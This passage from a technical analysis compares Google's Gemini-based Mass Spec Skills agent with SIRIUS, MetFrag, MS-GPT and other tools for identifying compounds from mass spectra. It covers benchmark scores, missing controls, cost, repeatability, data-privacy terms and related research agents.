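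The two figures agree only roughly. One correct answer out of 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.4% to 10%, and the tests used different models and spectra. Gemini may also have had a harder task, because Claude received the molecular formula, whereas the news reports describe Gemini as working from the peaks alone. Some of Gemini's failures could therefore be arithmetic errors or wrong formulas.

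Fixing those errors would probably not have been enough. With the right formula and correctly labelled peaks, Claude still identified only one undocumented compound in 50. DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded because the unknown differed by one small change from a drug it had memorized, and a typical made-to-order compound may not be that similar to any well-known compound. Mass Spec Skills gave Gemini candidates from spectral libraries and PubChem, which probably improved its accuracy more than the help with calculations did.

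## Mass Spec Skills beside the established software

As of 5 December 2026, ten days after the release, nobody appeared to have tested Mass Spec Skills on the same spectra as SIRIUS, MetFrag or an ordinary library search. No published reaction from mass spectrometrists had turned up either. EconoTimes and 杨 relay Google's account and quote no outside chemist. For now, anyone choosing between the agent and the older software has to rely on separate tests with different rules.

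### What each score measures

| System | User supplies | Formula given | Source of candidates | What counts as correct | Headline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass Spec Skills | Peaks, tolerances | No | Spectral libraries, PubChem | Exact structure | About 97% of attempts on 100 spectra |
| GNPS library search | Peaks | No | Recorded spectra | GNPS users judge the match correct | 91% of rated matches |
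| CSI:FingerID (2023) | Peaks | Yes | PubChem | Right structure ranks first | 50% of 127 spectra |
| MetFrag (2016) | Peaks | Yes | PubChem | Right structure ranks first | 6% of 473 spectra, or 71% with retention times and literature counts |
| MS-GPT | Peaks | Yes | The model writes them | Right structure ranks first | 10.2%, first published as 23.9% |
| Matterworks agent with MS-GPT | Peaks | Yes | Claude's memory, MS-GPT | Right structure ranks first | 56% of 100 spectra |

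The 91% for library search covers only spectra that matched a library entry. In an average public dataset, about 5.5% of spectra have a match, and the rest don't count toward the score.

Asher and colleagues cite 23.9% as the best de novo accuracy in August 2026, before the correction. That figure isn't directly comparable with Google's 97%, because the two tests involve different tasks. Given caffeine's spectrum, Google's agent can look for a recorded spectrum of caffeine and then for known structures with caffeine's formula. MS-GPT has to write out the structure with no list to choose from. Its task is easier in one respect, because it receives the correct formula, which the agent has to work out.

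Running the agent on MassSpecGym would give comparable scores only if someone also restricted its searches. Most of the benchmark's molecules come from public spectral libraries, so the agent could look up many of the answers. Running SIRIUS, MetFrag and MS-GPT on Google's 100 spectra would be simpler, since all three could process the spectra as they are.

### What Gemini adds to the tools

Comparing Mass Spec Skills with SIRIUS would partly compare SIRIUS with itself, because the agent used SIRIUS to find the formula in Google's example. A chemist could run the same tools without Gemini, so the agent's value depends on what Gemini adds.

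The clearest benefit is that the chemist has almost nothing to set up. Without an agent, a chemist who wants to run one unknown through matchms, SIRIUS and MetFrag has to install three programs, learn their settings and convert files between them. *MetaboT* (Bekbergenova, Pradi and colleagues, 2025), which presents another agent for mass spectrometry data, argues that the need for programming and statistical skills limits what researchers get out of their data.

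Gemini can also adapt the procedure to the spectrum. In Keys and Gentry's searches, for example, requiring six paired peaks excluded nearly all the matches for tyrosine. An agent could relax that requirement for a spectrum with few peaks before concluding that the library lacks the compound.

When the tools give conflicting results, a language model can weigh them against each other. Asher and colleagues, for example, told Claude to trust the peaks if a tool's answer conflicted with them. If the evidence could not separate two candidates, Claude had to keep the tool's order and stop. It also had to name the peak, neutral loss or tool result behind any change from its initial ranking.

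The benefit was uneven. With FRIGID, the agent correctly identified two undocumented compounds whose structures FRIGID had not proposed, but it failed to rank the correct structure first for two others that FRIGID had proposed. It therefore identified as many undocumented compounds as it would have by picking the correct structure every time FRIGID listed it.

The last advantage is a report that a chemist can read. Google's earlier release of drug-design skills shows why the details matter. *Google, Antigravity용 Cheminformatics Skills 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of that release, describes a demonstration in which the agent went from a literature search to new molecular designs in about an hour, work that usually takes days. The demonstration also showed R² values of 0.38, 0.26, 0.20 and −0.16 for its predictive models, measured on 15 to 17 compounds kept out of training. An R² of 1 means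 the predictions are perfect, and a negative value means they are worse than always guessing the average. A chemist who saw only the finished designs would not know how weak the predictions behind them were.

### The case for a fixed script

A programmer can turn many of these decisions into rules. A script could require four paired peaks when a spectrum has fewer than eight, try the sodium adduct whenever the proton adduct gives poor candidates, and print every structure whose score is close to the best. It could fill in a standard report with the annotated peaks and their errors. The rules may be wrong, but anyone can read them and test each one separately on known compounds.

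A script, unlike a language model, also isn't trained on chemistry papers. Claude did far better on famous compounds than on obscure ones, so a language model may choose caffeine over isocaffeine when the two tie, because caffeine is famous. MetFrag also favours well-known compounds if the user switches on literature counts, but the user can see that weight and set it to zero, which isn't possible with a language model's familiarity with a compound.

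The script handles only the problems its author foresaw. A mislabelled adduct is easy to foresee, but an odd mixture of two compounds in one spectrum may not be. The choice between the script and the agent therefore depends on how often unforeseen cases occur and how often Gemini handles them correctly.

### The missing control

EconoTimes does not describe a control in which Google ran the same tools without a language model, which would show how much of the 97% comes from Gemini.

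A comparison with a script would not be hard to arrange. The script would clean each of the 100 spectra with the same settings, search the same libraries and report the top match if its score passed a cutoff. For the remaining spectra, it would take the best formula from SIRIUS, fetch the PubChem structures with that formula, rank them by in-silico fragmentation and report the top-ranked one. The developers would have to fix the cutoff and other settings beforehand on different spectra, because tuning them on the 100 test spectra would favour the script.

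Gemini would mainly add convenience on this kind of sample if the script identified 95 compounds, but Gemini's decisions would account for a large part of the result if the script identified 60.

Because both systems would work on the same spectra, the analysis would need only the compounds on which they differed. Suppose the agent identified 97 compounds and the script 91, and the script got none right that the agent missed. If the two were equally good, all six differences would favour the same system about one time in 32:

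2 × (1/2)⁶ = 1/32 ≈ 0.03

That is just enough to pass the usual threshold of 0.05. With five differences the probability would be about 0.06, so a script that identified 92 or more compounds would not differ significantly from the agent. Telling them apart would require a harder or larger set of spectra.

The Matterworks study includes the corresponding control, a test of MS-GPT alone. On its 100 compounds, Claude alone identified 27%, MS-GPT alone 33%, and the two together 56%. Adding tools to Claude raised its score by 29 percentage points, but that comparison can't show whether Claude contributed anything beyond MS-GPT's own answers. Comparing the combined score with MS-GPT's shows that Claude added 23 points.

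Most of those 23 points came from documented compounds. Google's test compounds are probably more like the undocumented ones, so Gemini's memory is unlikely to have contributed much to the 97%. Gemini's skill in operating the tools could still have contributed a lot.

### Time and cost for a whole study

The table scales the available figures up to a study of 5,000 spectra, processed one at a time.

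| Method | Time per spectrum | Cost per spectrum | 5,000 spectra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of public data with microbeMASST | Under 1 second | No figure | About an hour |
| MS-GPT, 100 molecules per spectrum | 3 seconds | No figure | About 4 hours |
| MS-GPT, 2,000 molecules per spectrum | 32 seconds | $0.036 | 44 hours, $180 |
| Matterworks agent with MS-GPT | 34 seconds for the tools, plus Claude's time | Up to $1.15 | Up to $5,750 |
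| Mass Spec Skills | Up to an hour in Google's test | No figure | Up to 208 days |

The 208 days is a maximum, because it assumes every run takes the full hour that Google allowed. If a typical run took ten minutes, 5,000 spectra would need about 35 days in sequence, or 17 hours with 50 agents working in parallel. Usage limits may prevent a laboratory from running that many agents at once. Google had to allow for quota errors even in its own test of 100 spectra.

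Nearly all of the Matterworks agent's cost comes from the language model. Asher and colleagues priced Claude Opus 5 at $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million tokens written, and a computer with a suitable graphics processor at about $4.10 an hour. At those prices, each spectrum cost up to $1.11 in tokens and about $0.04 in computing. The $1.11 is an upper bound because they priced every input token at the full rate.

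A cheaper model could change the comparison. A model that did the same work at a tenth of the token price would cost about $0.15 per spectrum and about $750 for the whole study. Flash's score in Google's test suggests that a lightweight model may be enough when the libraries or PubChem contain the answer. Asher and colleagues tested only Opus 5, so there is no similar evidence for de novo work.

Running MS-GPT on all 5,000 spectra and the Matterworks agent on only the 100 most important would cost at most $295, about a twentieth of the price of running the agent on all of them.

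### Repeatability and confidence scores

A language model usually generates text with some randomness, so unlike a library search with fixed settings, the agent may call different tools or stop earlier on a second run. The news reports don't include how often its answers changed between Google's three attempts. If 3% of them changed, a second run would change 150 identifications in a study of 5,000 spectra.

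Asher and colleagues kept one answer per compound for each set of tools, so they did not measure this variation either. They did control other sources of it by specifying the exact version of Claude and storing the result of each tool call, so that an identical call returned the same output. To reproduce an analysis years later, a laboratory would need similar records and would also need Google to keep the old version of Gemini available. CSI:FingerID has a milder form of the same problem because it runs on a remote server.

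The older software is ahead on confidence scores. A chemist can apply COSMIC or a decoy search to 5,000 spectra at once and look only at the answers that pass a confidence cutoff.

Neither EconoTimes nor 杨 mentions a comparable score for Mass Spec Skills. The agent gives the chemist a chain of evidence to review, which works well for ten unknowns. Even at two minutes per report, reviewing 5,000 spectra would take 167 hours, more than four working weeks.

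Language models can state a probability for each answer, and Asher and colleagues asked Claude to do so. But they scored the answers by rank, so their study doesn't show whether structures that Claude gave a probability of 0.9 were right 90% of the time. Until someone checks whether Gemini's probabilities are accurate, a laboratory could have the agent run COSMIC or a decoy search and include the result in its report.

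### Unpublished data and licences

A drug company may not want to send the spectrum of an unpatented compound to a cloud service. The peak list alone reveals something about the molecule, and the agent's report adds a proposed structure. Gemini runs on Google's servers, so using the plugin means sending this information to Google.

The user's sign-in method then determines how Google may use it. *Antigravity data training opt out*, a thread on Google's developer forum, quotes terms under which Google may use a person's interactions until that person emails to request their deletion. The terms exempt access through Google Workspace or Google Cloud, where Google does not collect prompts, content or the model's responses.

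Individual users can turn off a setting called "Enable Telemetry". In another thread, *How can I completely opt out of the use of my data*, a user of Antigravity 2.0 could not find a separate setting for model training. Someone replied that turning off telemetry also opts the user out of training, but nobody in the thread established whether the terms of use guarantee this.

j1251, in *Data privacy for commercial use*, asked how to get full protection for a commercial product. The reply, apparently from Google staff, was that turning telemetry off stops the collection of interaction data used to improve the service. Signing in with a Google Cloud project was then open only to invited teams. 杨 now reports that companies can use Google Cloud credentials, which looks like the safer route for confidential work. All three threads predate Mass Spec Skills, so a company should check the current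 terms.

A fixed script can run entirely on the laboratory's own computers if it uses matchms, SIRIUS's formula tools and MetFrag but leaves out CSI:FingerID and COSMIC, which need the remote server. Asher and colleagues built a local copy of PubChem's records from its bulk downloads to select their compounds, and a laboratory could prepare a candidate file for MetFrag in a similar way.

Licences complicate the choice too. The new drug-design skills were not in Google's public repository on 4 November, the day after their release, according to *Google, Antigravity용 Cheminformatics Skills 출시*. Google may distribute Mass Spec Skills the same way, as a plugin without public code, whereas MetFrag has an open licence. If the plugin calls CSI:FingerID, commercial users would presumably also need a licence from Bright Giant.

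### Other agents for mass spectrometry data

Other agents work at different stages of the analysis. SelectScience's *mzassist adds AI to mass spectrometry* describes a product from the company mzio that helps process data and choose processing settings. The product is not tied to one manufacturer's instruments. Data processing comes before identification, so mzassist could complement an agent like Google's.

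Several research agents attempt identification itself, and Asher and colleagues summarise their results. One, built on the GNPS2 platform, combines a language model with tools that align spectra, list possible structures and check them against the mass, adduct and retention time. It proposed identities for several unannotated metabolites, and experiments later confirmed them. These confirmations are stronger evidence that an agent is useful on real unknowns than Google's test provides, though they don't give an error rate.

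MetaboAnnotate uses several agents and three programs that predict fragments, and it chooses the structure on which the programs agree best. It ranked the right structure first for 36.5% of the CASMI 2016 spectra and 28.2% of those from 2022. The 2022 result is close to the 26% that Kai Dührkop scored in the contest itself.

MSAgent gives a language model more than 50 tools. In one test, it revised structures proposed by a de novo generator and made them about 40% more similar to the true ones on average. The test compared MSAgent with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, working without tools. Like Google's test, it lacks a run of the tools on their own.

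MS4MS focuses on formulas before it searches spectral libraries. It found the right formula for 92.0% of MassSpecGym's test spectra, compared with 39.5% for the program Zhao and colleagues used. If that result holds up, MS4MS could help de novo generators, which lose much of their accuracy when they work from a predicted formula. A gap this large needs an independent check because Liu and colleagues found faults in so many MassSpecGym results.

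MetaboT is used after compounds have been identified. It answers questions using a knowledge graph, which is a database of linked facts. In the published test, the graph linked plant extracts to their spectra, annotated compounds and biological activities. Researchers normally have to query such a database in a specialised language called SPARQL, but MetaboT lets them ask in ordinary English, for example, which bioactive compounds the plant *Tabernaemontana coffeoides* contains.

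In MetaboT, one agent checks that the question fits the database and that the database includes the plant. Another looks up the plant's official identifier, because language models often invent identifiers. A separate agent writes and runs the query, then revises it and tries again if nothing comes back. According to Asher and colleagues, MetaboT answered 41 of 49 expert-written questions correctly (83.7%). GPT-4o, with a single attempt and none of these steps, answered four correctly.

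Bekbergenova and colleagues released MetaboT under the Apache License 2.0 and archived the version they evaluated, so other researchers can repeat the test. MetaboT's answers depend on the annotations in the database. If someone has recorded a plant's isocaffeine as caffeine, MetaboT will list caffeine among the plant's compounds even when its query is correct.
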